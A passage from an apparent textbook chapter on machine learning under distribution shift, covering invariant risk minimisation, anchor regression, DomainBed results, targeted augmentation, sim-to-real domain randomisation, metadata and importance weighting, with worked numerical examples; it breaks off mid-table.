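Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, $w$ is a number that multiplies its output, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The gradient shows whether scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the risk in environment $e$. The penalty is zero when no such change would reduce the risk in any environment.

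We can work this out for the coloured digits by coding label, colour and shape as $+1$ or $-1$ and predicting $a\times\text{colour}+b\times\text{shape}$ under squared error. The best multiple of colour alone is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single multiple is best in both. The best multiple of shape alone is 0.5 in both. When the model can combine the two features, the penalty is zero only for $a=0$, $b=0.5$ and for the model that always predicts zero. Always predicting zero has a higher risk, so a heavy penalty leads to the model that uses shape alone.

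*Risk extrapolation*, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises differences in risk directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe it as an approximation to IRM that reduces the variance of the average errors across environments:

$$\min_f\ \operatorname{mean}_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}_e R_e(f).$$

On the coloured digits, a classifier based on colour has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, which gives a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. A classifier based on shape has an error rate of 0.25 in both, so its variance is zero. The shape classifier therefore has the lower sum of mean and $\beta$ times variance once $\beta$ exceeds 40. Quantile risk minimisation with $\alpha$ close to 1 succeeded on these data for a similar reason.

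Equal risk is the wrong requirement when some environments are noisier than others. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $Y$ equals its cause $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The stable rule predicts $Y$ by $X_1$, and its mean squared errors are 10 and 20. A fixed rule that relies mostly on $X_2$ can have errors of about 0.92 and 0.96, so risk extrapolation would favour it. Invariant causal prediction also has trouble here, because it requires the stable rule's errors to have the same distribution in both environments, and they don't. The stable rule does satisfy IRM's requirement, because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments.

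### Anchor regression and the size of the change

*Anchor regression* does not try to remove every unstable feature. It uses them to an extent that depends on how large a change the builders expect. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, describe its setting as a linear model,

$$X = A_e+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta^{*\top}X+\xi,$$

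where $A_e$ is a shift in the inputs that depends on the environment. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ can be correlated because of unmeasured factors. An ordinary regression exploits this correlation, which improves its predictions as long as the inputs do not shift much. Anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk for shifts in the same directions as those in training, with a mean square up to $\gamma$ times as large. For a single input, its coefficient is

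$$\beta=\beta^*+\frac{c}{v+\gamma s},$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the noise terms, $v$ is the variance of $\eta$, and $s$ is the mean squared shift in training. At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ grows, the coefficient approaches $\beta^*$.

For example, suppose $\beta^*$, $c$, $v$ and $s$ all equal 1 and $\xi$ has variance 2. The table gives the mean squared error for three sizes of shift.

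| | Coefficient | Mean squared shift 1 | Mean squared shift 9 | Mean squared shift 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma=1$) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 26.25 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=9$) | 1.1 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.81 |
| Stable relation only ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the builders know that shifts will be at most three times as large as in training (nine times in mean square), using the stable relation alone is more cautious than necessary. They cannot estimate $\gamma$ from the data, because $\gamma$ describes environments nobody has observed.

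### Does any stable relation exist?

Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in their inputs and in the amount of noise in the label, but not in the expected label given its direct causes. A hospital that started recording biopsy results instead of radiologists' opinions would break this rule. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that the relation is most likely to be stable when people label images by looking at them, as with photographs of animals, and less likely to be stable when an X-ray is paired with a biopsy result.

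Label shift is a particular problem for IRM. As the comparison of Duke and Emory showed, a change in class frequencies changes the chance of malignancy for a given appearance. No feature of the image then implies the same chance at both sites, unless it settles the diagnosis with certainty, so the IRM constraint would reject even a perfect description of the tumour. The distribution of appearances within each class does stay the same, and builders would need a method that relies on that instead. Such methods can also solve the coloured digits, because the class frequencies and the mix of digits are equal in all three environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues point out that these methods would fail if the mix of digits changed.

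The builders therefore have to decide which quantity is stable before they choose a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind these methods untestable. Training data can refute such an assumption if the relation differs between two training hospitals, but can't confirm it, because a relation that is the same at both may still change at the third.

### Changes that training never showed

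A relation can also look stable because the training environments do not differ in ways that would test it. If builders split one dataset at random, both halves have the same distribution, so every shortcut is equally strong in each. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, says that variation in shortcuts across training environments is crucial to the method's success. Its experiments create this variation by constructing environments with shortcuts of different strengths, but builders who receive data from five hospitals usually cannot do that.

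*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another version of the coloured digits, with two colours per label. In one experiment, the two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in the first environment and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ordinary training, although a model given grey digits worked perfectly. IRM probably failed because each label seems to have had its own pair of colours. If so, colour identified the label perfectly in every training environment, and only the ratio of the two colours varied.

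Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* that such records are often lost when people combine data from several sources, or withheld for privacy. Their method groups examples by which of several models predicts them best. It worked in simulated physical and biological systems, where each environment follows its own equations, but hospitals may not differ so clearly.

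Kostin and colleagues analyse what is still possible when the inputs shift in new directions. In their linear model, training data reveal the true coefficients $\beta^*$ only along directions in which the inputs shifted during training. For other directions, many values of $\beta^*$ fit the data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case risk for the same model. The risk is then only *partially identified*, which means that the data narrow it down to a set of values. Kostin and colleagues propose to minimise the highest value in the set:

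$$\gamma'\big(C+\|\beta_{\text{new}}\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^{S}-\beta)^\top M(\beta^{S}-\beta)+R_0(\beta).$$

The last term is the ordinary risk in a reference environment. The middle term is the risk added by shifts in directions that also shifted during training, where $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that can be identified from the training data and $M$ describes the training shifts. The first term is the risk added by shifts in new directions, where $\gamma'$ is the mean-square size of the new shift, $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is the part of the model that relies on those directions, and $C$ bounds the unknown part of $\beta^*$.

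Suppose a model gives a weight of 1 to an input that never shifted in training, and the true weight could be anything from $-2$ to 2 (invented numbers). If the input shifts with a mean square of 4, the first term is $4\times(2+1)^2=36$, because the true weight might be $-2$. A model that ignores the input reduces the term to 16, the lowest value any model can achieve.

The best achievable risk levels off as the shift in familiar directions grows, but it keeps rising in proportion to $\gamma'$ when the shift is in new directions. Once the shift in new directions is large enough, the best model ignores those directions completely. Anchor regression generally does not, so its worst-case risk rises faster. If all the shift is in new directions, this risk rises at the same rate as for ordinary regression.

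Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which the experimenters had knocked out one of those three genes. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression and the related method DRIG did best. When some test cells had a different gene knocked out, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the new method did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar knockouts. This is encouraging for a method whose guarantee covers only linear models, but predicting from three genes is much simpler than recognising what is in an image.

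### Can the data identify the stable relation?

Even if the environments vary in the right ways, there may be too few of them. Suppose the coloured digits also have a border, which predicts the label with 90% accuracy in the first training environment and 80% in the second, while colour is 80% accurate in the first and 90% in the second. The accuracy of each shortcut varies, but the relation between the label and the number of shortcuts pointing to "5–9" stays the same. In both environments, the probability that the label is "5–9" is 97% when both shortcuts point to it and 50% when they disagree. The count therefore satisfies the full IRM constraint, and it predicts the label better than shape does. If the accuracy of both shortcuts then fell to 10%, a classifier based on the count would be right only 10% of the time. A third training environment, with colour 85% accurate and the border 60%,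 would have shown that the relation between the count and the label can change.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in training implies stability everywhere if there are enough environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways. With $d$ observed variables and a representation of $r$ dimensions, the number is roughly

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}.$$

The theorem requires about 100 environments for a 10-dimensional representation of 100 variables, and about 52 for a 50-dimensional one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* calls the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but it has no equivalent theorem for non-linear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a linear mixture of stable and unstable features that appears stable in the observed environments and has strictly lower risk than the best predictor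 based on stable features alone. Minimising risk therefore favours the mixture.

The practical penalty can fail even where the original constraint would work. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether an unstable model could pass both the risk term and the penalty, and a small change to the earlier calculation shows that it can. If shape predicts the label with 90% accuracy instead of 75%, and colour stays as it was, the penalty is zero for both the model $0.8\times\text{shape}$ and the unstable model $0.33\times\text{colour}+0.625\times\text{shape}$.

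| | Squared error, colour 80% | Squared error, colour 90% | Squared error, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shape and colour | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 would choose the second model because its training error is lower. More training environments would not help, since the penalty on this model is zero whatever the relation between colour and label. The model would still classify by shape, which has the larger weight, but its confidence would be badly wrong in the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a setting where IRM prefers a predictor that generalises worse, and reports failures of IRMv1 in several versions of the coloured digits.

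### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, each tested with different data, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. The first release had seven datasets and nine algorithms. The algorithms included ordinary training, IRM and GroupDRO. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN make features statistically similar across environments. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG trains a model to adapt from some training environments to others.

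They hid each environment in turn and trained on the rest. For every algorithm and hidden environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Except on the digits, all algorithms started from the same large pretrained network (ResNet-50) and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

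A method also needs a rule for choosing among the 20 models, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside 20% of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that the target resembles the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains with the same settings several times, leaving out a different training environment each time. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out, then retrains on all of them. This assumes that the training environments and the target are draws from one distribution over environments.
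- *Test-domain validation*, or the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because domain generalisation assumes there are no such data.

The table below shows average accuracy on hidden environments with training-domain validation. The last column gives the accuracy of whichever of the nine algorithms did best in that row.

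| Dataset | What varies | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Relation of colour to label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated digits | Angle | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Photograph collection | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| PACS | Art, cartoon, photograph, sketch | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 47.2% | 47.9% | 49.3% |
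| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

No algorithm beat the average of ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any selection rule:

| | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
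| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, varied training images and careful tuning, and add that other methods might gain as much from the same improvements.

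The average for the coloured digits obscures the most informative result, which came when the hidden environment was the one where colour is right 10% of the time. IRM scored 65.2% with oracle selection and ordinary training scored 30.0%, but with training-domain validation they scored 10.1% and 10.0%. IRM could produce a model that used shape, but training-domain validation did not select it because a model that uses colour is more accurate on the training environments. Leave-one-out validation did no better. With two training environments, it trains on one at a time, so the reliability of colour never varies during training, and a model that uses colour still does well on the environment left out.

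According to *Fishr* (2021), the published IRM settings for the coloured digits came from a search of 50 random trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257. Builders without target labels have no obvious way to know that they need a penalty that large.

The results on the other datasets provide less evidence about stable relations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in those datasets the environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for an image. Ordinary training can then do well without removing any feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt that all the tasks are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

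Later work has not overturned the main finding, though its exact numbers need some caution. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) found that DomainBed's published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they generated different settings. In the experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, CORAL beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) compared ordinary training with IRM on PACS, training on two styles and testing on the other two. Ordinary training did better in five of the six combinations and averaged 83.5%, against 80.6% for IRM. IRM led by 3.1 points when trained on art and cartoons, because it was more accurate on sketches. Kostin and colleagues attribute such disappointing results mainly to a mismatch between the changes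 a method is designed for and those in the test.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Stable relations are often causal, which suggests that model builders should use only the causes of the label to predict it. Researchers still disagree about whether they should. Nastl and Hardt posed this question in the title of a 2024 paper, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) addresses a related one.

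The theoretical case for causal features is strong if changes between environments can be arbitrarily large. Arjovsky and colleagues state that, across the environments they allow, a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the label. In their example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, $X_2$ could be set to a million in some environment, and any model that gave it weight would fail. In simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label, IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ordinary training and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the problem. The simulations did not measure accuracy in a real target environment.

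One objection to relying on stable relations is that builders give up accuracy. In the same example, the causal rule has squared errors of 10 and 20 in training, while a rule that also uses $X_2$ has errors below 1. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training can do better than causal methods when changes in the inputs are limited, or when they affect the label or unmeasured factors directly.

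An effect of the label can also be stable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* compares three classifiers in a constructed example. One uses an unstable feature and is almost perfect in training, but has a 50% error rate in the target environment. Another uses only the direct causes of the label and has a 20% error rate everywhere. The third uses only an effect of the label. No causal rule for choosing features would have selected that effect, but the classifier has a low error rate everywhere because the process that produces the effect never changes.

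Medical imaging looks more like the third classifier. A tumour causes its appearance on a mammogram, so a model restricted to the causes of cancer could use the patient's age and family history but would have to ignore the image. Builders should therefore check whether the process that links each feature to the label could change at the new site. It could for a mark that one hospital's staff add to suspicious scans, but probably not for the shape of a mass, even though both are effects of the disease.

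## Knowing what kind of change to expect

Builders can often say what will be different about the target even when they have no data from it. A new wildlife camera will have a different background, a new clinic will have older patients, and a robot may have to walk on slippery floors. This knowledge can help builders decide which features a model should ignore, which the methods in the previous section determine from the training environments. Anchor regression already uses knowledge about the size of the shift. Builders can also use what they know to alter the training examples, vary the settings of a simulator, or give the model a description of its environment.

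### Which features to randomise

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored photographs, with the same labels. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analyse which alterations help in new environments. They classify features by whether they vary between environments and whether they help to predict the label across all environments. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the four kinds are:

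| | Helps to predict the species | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies between cameras** | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | The particular trees behind the animal |
| **Similar at every camera** | The animal's appearance | The direction the animal faces |

*Targeted augmentation* randomises only the features that vary between cameras and do not help identify the animal, here the particular trees. Generic augmentations, such as mirroring, change features like the direction the animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentations try to randomise everything that varies between cameras, including the habitat. But habitat helps identify the animal, especially when it is blurred, because a wild African elephant will not appear in Guatemala.

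For the iWildCam photographs, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and paste it onto a background from another training camera, but only if that camera also photographed that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

Their theory explains why a model would use the trees at all. If only two training cameras are in forests and both happen to have a fallen log in view, the log predicts forest species. More photographs from the same cameras would not correct this, but more cameras would.

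They study a linear model with $D$ training environments and $p$ features that vary between environments. Let

$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta\|^2}{1+\gamma^2},$$

where $\beta$ contains the true weights of the informative features among these $p$, $\tau^2$ is the variance of each feature's mean across environments, and $\gamma^2$ is the ratio of $\tau^2$ to the feature's variance within an environment. With unlimited data from each training environment, the expected risk exceeds that of the best model by:

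- at least $K(1-D/p)$ with no augmentation or a generic one, if $D<p$;
- exactly $K$ if the builders randomise every feature that varies;
- at most an amount of order $K\log D/D$ with targeted augmentation, if $\gamma^2>1$ and $D$ is large enough relative to the number of informative features.

For example, with 505 varying features, 5 of them informative, $\gamma^2=10$ and 200 training environments, the excess risk is at least 60% of $K$ without augmentation and at most about 7% of $K$ with targeted augmentation. If the builders randomise every varying feature, the excess risk stays at $K$ however many environments they add.

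### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and BirdCalls. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, three of which supply the training data. Stain colour varies with each hospital's technique, so they randomised it but left the cell shapes unchanged. In BirdCalls, the task is to identify birds in recordings, and the training data come from nine microphones. They pasted each call onto other recordings from the same region and varied the sound level.

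In new environments, targeted augmentation did better than every method it was compared with, including generic augmentations, IRM and CORAL. Its macro F1 on iWildCam was 36.5, against 33.3 for the best of the other methods, and on BirdCalls it was 37.8, against 31.8. On Camelyon17 its accuracy was 90.5%, against 75.3%.

These results are from 2023, and the gains were already smaller with a stronger starting model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. CLIP without augmentation did better on both datasets than the smaller models did with augmentation.

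Later work has mostly tried to reduce the manual design. *Connect Later* (2024) gives a general recipe in which the builders choose a feature that differs between source and target, estimate its distribution in the target, and generate altered examples with values from that distribution. This requires them to know how the feature is distributed in the target, not just that it will change. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) and *D-GAP* (2025) use the same four kinds of feature. *D-GAP* sets the strength of each alteration by measuring the model's sensitivity instead of following hand-written rules.

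In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) question whether builders need resource-intensive targeted augmentations. They argue that random augmentations have underperformed partly because they interfere with each other during training, so the model loses features it had learned. When they corrected for this, random augmentation performed strongly on benchmarks with a single training environment. It could therefore be a reasonable choice for builders who can't specify what change to expect.

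### Randomising a feature that carries information

Gao and colleagues also tested a flawed design, in which they pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region. This randomises habitat as well. The table gives macro F1.

| | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | BirdCalls, familiar microphones | BirdCalls, new microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
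| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Habitat randomised too | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Habitat preserved | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

The mistake lowered scores by 1.8 points on new cameras and 4.1 on new microphones, but the flawed augmentation was still much better than none. On familiar microphones, the flawed version scored slightly higher than the correct one, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem. Builders with several training environments should therefore hold out whole environments when they compare augmentations.

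The mistake can be more serious when the feature that shifts is also informative. In an invented example, masses with a certain appearance are malignant in 60% of women over 50 and 20% of younger women at every hospital, and half the training patients are over 50. A model that uses age classifies these masses as malignant only in the older women and is wrong for 30% of the training patients. The company expects older patients at a new clinic, so it randomises the recorded ages to make the model ignore age. The model now learns that 40% of these masses are malignant, classifies all of them as benign, and is wrong for 40% of the training patients.

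If 80% of the new clinic's patients with such masses are over 50, the first model is wrong 36% of the time and the second 52%. The company was right that the age distribution would change, but the relation between age and the label stayed the same, so the model should have kept using age.

### Varying the physics of a simulator

Robot builders often train a controller in a simulator because practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it. The simulator's physics never match reality exactly. *Domain randomisation* tries to make the controller work despite the difference:

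1. List the parameters that might differ, such as mass, friction or lighting, and choose a range for each.
2. Draw new values from these ranges for each simulated attempt.
3. Train the controller to achieve the highest average score over all the draws.
4. Run it on the real robot without further training.

The ranges define a distribution over environments, and training minimises the expected risk over that distribution. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) is an early example. Its simulator varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and gate appearance, and the resulting system flew a real drone about as well as a system trained on real data.

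The alternative is *system identification*, in which builders measure the real robot and set the simulator to match. They can also combine the two by randomising within narrow ranges around the measured values.

### Wide ranges or measured values

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, compared these options on real racing drones. They trained one controller on wide parameter ranges that covered both a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone. They trained others on values measured for one drone, with each parameter varying by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The table gives the number of gates that the 3-inch drone passed in 12 seconds, over three flights.

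| Training | In simulation | Real flights |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ranges for both drones | 42 | 31 |
| Measured values ±30% | 41 | 37 |
| Measured values ±20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| Measured values ±10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| Measured values only | 46 | 5–7 |

The controller trained only on the measured values tied for best in simulation but was nearly useless in reality. Varying those values by 10% during training was enough to fix this. The controller trained on the wide ranges passed about a fifth fewer gates than the one trained with 10% variation, but it could also fly the 5-inch drone.

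Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, reached a different conclusion about randomisation. They trained a controller for a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator in place of the real system. Both simulators used the same equations, but the pendulum's true mass and length were unknown during training. Scores are negative, and higher is better. Training at a wrong initial guess scored −771, and training over a wide range that contained the true values scored only slightly better, at −749. After 10 measurement runs on the target system, training at the estimated values scored −344, and 50 runs improved this only to −337. Whenever there were any measurements, varying the parameters by up to 50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

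Rizvi and Tomar explain that a controller trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They add that it may have needed longer training. When they moved the true values even further from the initial guess, randomisation did help a controller that had no measurements.

The disagreement probably arises mainly because the pendulum's simulator could reproduce the target exactly once the two values were right, whereas no simulator reproduces a real drone exactly. Rizvi and Tomar name friction, delays and loose gears as effects that could make randomisation more valuable, but did not test them.

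An experiment on a real four-legged robot also supports measurement. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) loaded the robot with 4.7 kg, about a third of its weight. They estimated its mass properties and motor behaviour from recorded movements, which they chose to reveal as much as possible about both. The table gives errors relative to a controller trained with standard ranges and no measurements.

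| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a speed | Following a tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranges, no measurements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wide ranges, no measurements | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Standard ranges, with measurements | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Wide randomisation ranges made the jumps much worse but improved the tilt task. The best controllers still used both measurements and some randomisation.

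Builders can also decide separately for each parameter whether to measure it or randomise it widely. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), the builders measured the joints of a robot arm and hand, but randomised the mass and friction of the objects it handles over wider ranges. This makes sense because only the objects change from task to task.

### Giving the model a description of its environment

A controller that knows the friction can adapt to each floor instead of using one compromise for all of them. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a controller an estimate of the physical parameters, which a second network inferred from recent movements. This worked better than ordinary domain randomisation in every setting, both in a standard control task and on a real robot arm that pushed a box. However, Ferede and colleagues found no clear improvement in simulation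 even when they gave their drone controller the true parameters. They call this result unexpected and suggest that longer training might change it.

For classifiers, the extra input can be *metadata*, which is information about the environment, such as a text description or an annotator's profile. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues prove that metadata can lower the achievable risk when the best prediction for an input differs between environments. Their more general result shows which differences matter:

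$$R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{informed}}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f^*_{\text{pool}}(X)\ne f^*_{\text{informed}}(X,M)\}\big].$$

Here $f^*_{\text{pool}}$ is the best classifier that receives only the input $X$, $f^*_{\text{informed}}$ is the best one that also receives the metadata $M$, and $\gamma(X,M)$ is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels given $X$ and $M$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. If there are two labels, the two sides are equal.

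Suppose a certain kind of image is malignant 90% of the time at hospital A and 60% of the time at hospital C, and is equally likely to come from either. The best label is "malignant" at both, so knowing the hospital does not reduce the error rate, even though the relation between input and label differs a lot. Knowing the hospital could still help a doctor who needs an accurate probability. In the earlier example, where the figures were 80% and 20%, knowing the hospital did reduce the error rate because the best label differed between the hospitals.

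Even when metadata cannot lower the achievable risk, it can help a model that is too simple to learn the best classifier from the input alone. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs lie between 0 and 2 in one environment, where the label changes at 1, and between 4 and 6 in the other, where it changes at 5. A flexible model can learn both changes from the input alone, but a model with a single threshold needs to know the environment. Similarly, on pictures in different styles, adding a text description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of the pretrained image model DINOv2, and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one.

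The model must also be able to combine the metadata with the input. On the sentiment data, Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the fixed outputs of two pretrained text models. Annotator profiles improved linear classifiers by less than one point, but improved small neural networks from 55.1% to 78.5% with one text model and from 53.9% to 83.4% with the other. In a linear classifier, an annotator's profile can only shift a label's score by the same amount for every sentence, so the classifier cannot represent two annotators who interpret a particular phrase in opposite ways.

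The much larger gain reported earlier for this dataset, from 49.1% to 90.5%, may not carry over to new annotators. The 12 fields in each profile, including age, income and politics, could often be enough to identify one person. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the 878 test annotators also labelled training sentences. If many did, the model may have learned individual annotators' habits. On the Amazon reviews, where all the test reviewers were new, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%.

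A model also needs many environments to learn what a description implies. The sentiment data had 1,481 training annotators. A company with five hospitals has only five descriptions, and many rules would fit them equally well.

### When the description is wrong or incomplete

A model that relies on metadata can do worse than one that does not if the metadata are wrong. In the earlier example, an image is malignant 80% of the time at hospital A and 20% at hospital C. A model given the correct hospital is wrong 20% of the time, and a model not given the hospital is wrong 50% of the time. If staff enter the wrong hospital, the first model is wrong 80% of the time. If a share $q$ of the entries is wrong, the first model's error rate is $(20+60q)\%$, so the metadata help only if fewer than half the entries are wrong.

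Builders can also leave out the change that occurs, as in the drone experiment. The measured values for how strongly each motor pitches the 3-inch drone range from 196 to 280, so varying them by 30% gives at most 364. For the 5-inch drone, the values start at 548. In simulation, the controller trained with 30% variation never crashed the 3-inch drone, but it crashed the 5-inch drone in 99.8% of runs. The controller trained with wide ranges crashed the 3-inch drone in 5.4% of runs and the 5-inch drone in 1.2%. Builders who had tested the first controller only within its training ranges would have thought it the safer of the two.

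Automatic methods for setting the ranges do not solve this problem. *Automatic domain randomisation* expands or contracts each range depending on how well the controller performs at its edges, but according to *Physical AI* (2026), it adapts only the parameters that builders selected. Varying the lighting, for example, cannot prepare a robot for a heavier load. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) adds that the real system is not guaranteed to lie within the chosen ranges, and that very broad ranges can make the controller too cautious. A description can also become outdated. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out until a learned model of its movements becomes dangerously inaccurate.

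Builders sometimes identify the right change but model it with the wrong equation. Sobanbabu and colleagues knew that real motors deliver less torque than commanded at high demand. When they modelled delivered torque as a fixed proportion of commanded torque, errors were 30% higher on the forward jump and 54% higher on the turning jump than when they assumed perfect motors. A curve that flattens at high demand, fitted separately for each type of joint, reduced the errors by 45% and 24%.

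Even correct information can do harm if it is incomplete. McConnell (2025), in *Meta Learning Not to Learn*, tested this on small synthetic problems with two measurements,

$$x_1=b+3y-z+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=b+3y+z+\text{noise},$$

where $y$ is the label, $z$ is a shortcut feature and $b$ is a constant that differs between tasks. The noise in $x_1$ has a variance of 9, and the noise in $x_2$ has a variance of only 0.01. Adding the two measurements cancels the shortcut, but a model that wants a low training error will rely on $x_2$, which is more precise and contains the shortcut. When McConnell gave the model correct information about $b$, it did better in familiar environments but much worse in new ones when it had only a few examples of the task. Knowing $b$ makes $x_2$ more informative, so the model has more reason to rely on it. When the training method also removed the influence of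 $z$, the same information about $b$ improved results in both familiar and new environments.

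## Using unlabelled inputs from the target

A hospital can often supply hundreds of images long before it can supply confirmed diagnoses. These images are a sample from the target's input distribution $Q(X)$. They show which inputs are common at the hospital and whether any look unlike the training images, but they give no direct evidence about $Q(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each label given the image.

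Suppose two hospitals receive the same mix of images, but every image that counts as malignant at the first counts as benign at the second, and vice versa. Unlabelled samples from the two hospitals have the same distribution, so a method that uses only these samples and the training data has no basis for choosing a different model for each hospital. If its model has an error rate of 10% at the first hospital, it has an error rate of 90% at the second. The average across the two is always 50%, the same as random guessing, however many unlabelled images are collected.

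Builders therefore need to add an assumption about the labels, and the methods below differ mainly in which one they add.

### Weighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, builders can estimate the target risk from labelled training data. For any model $f$,

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],$$

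with integrals in place of sums for continuous inputs. The weight $w$ is the density ratio. Because $Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$ under covariate shift, these factors cancel and leave $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$, which does not involve the label. *Importance weighting* multiplies each training example's loss by this weight. With exact weights, the average is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, as Liu and colleagues note.

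Suppose a car detector's training images are mostly from the daytime, while its users drive mostly at night (invented numbers).

| | Share of training | Share of target | Weight | Error rate |
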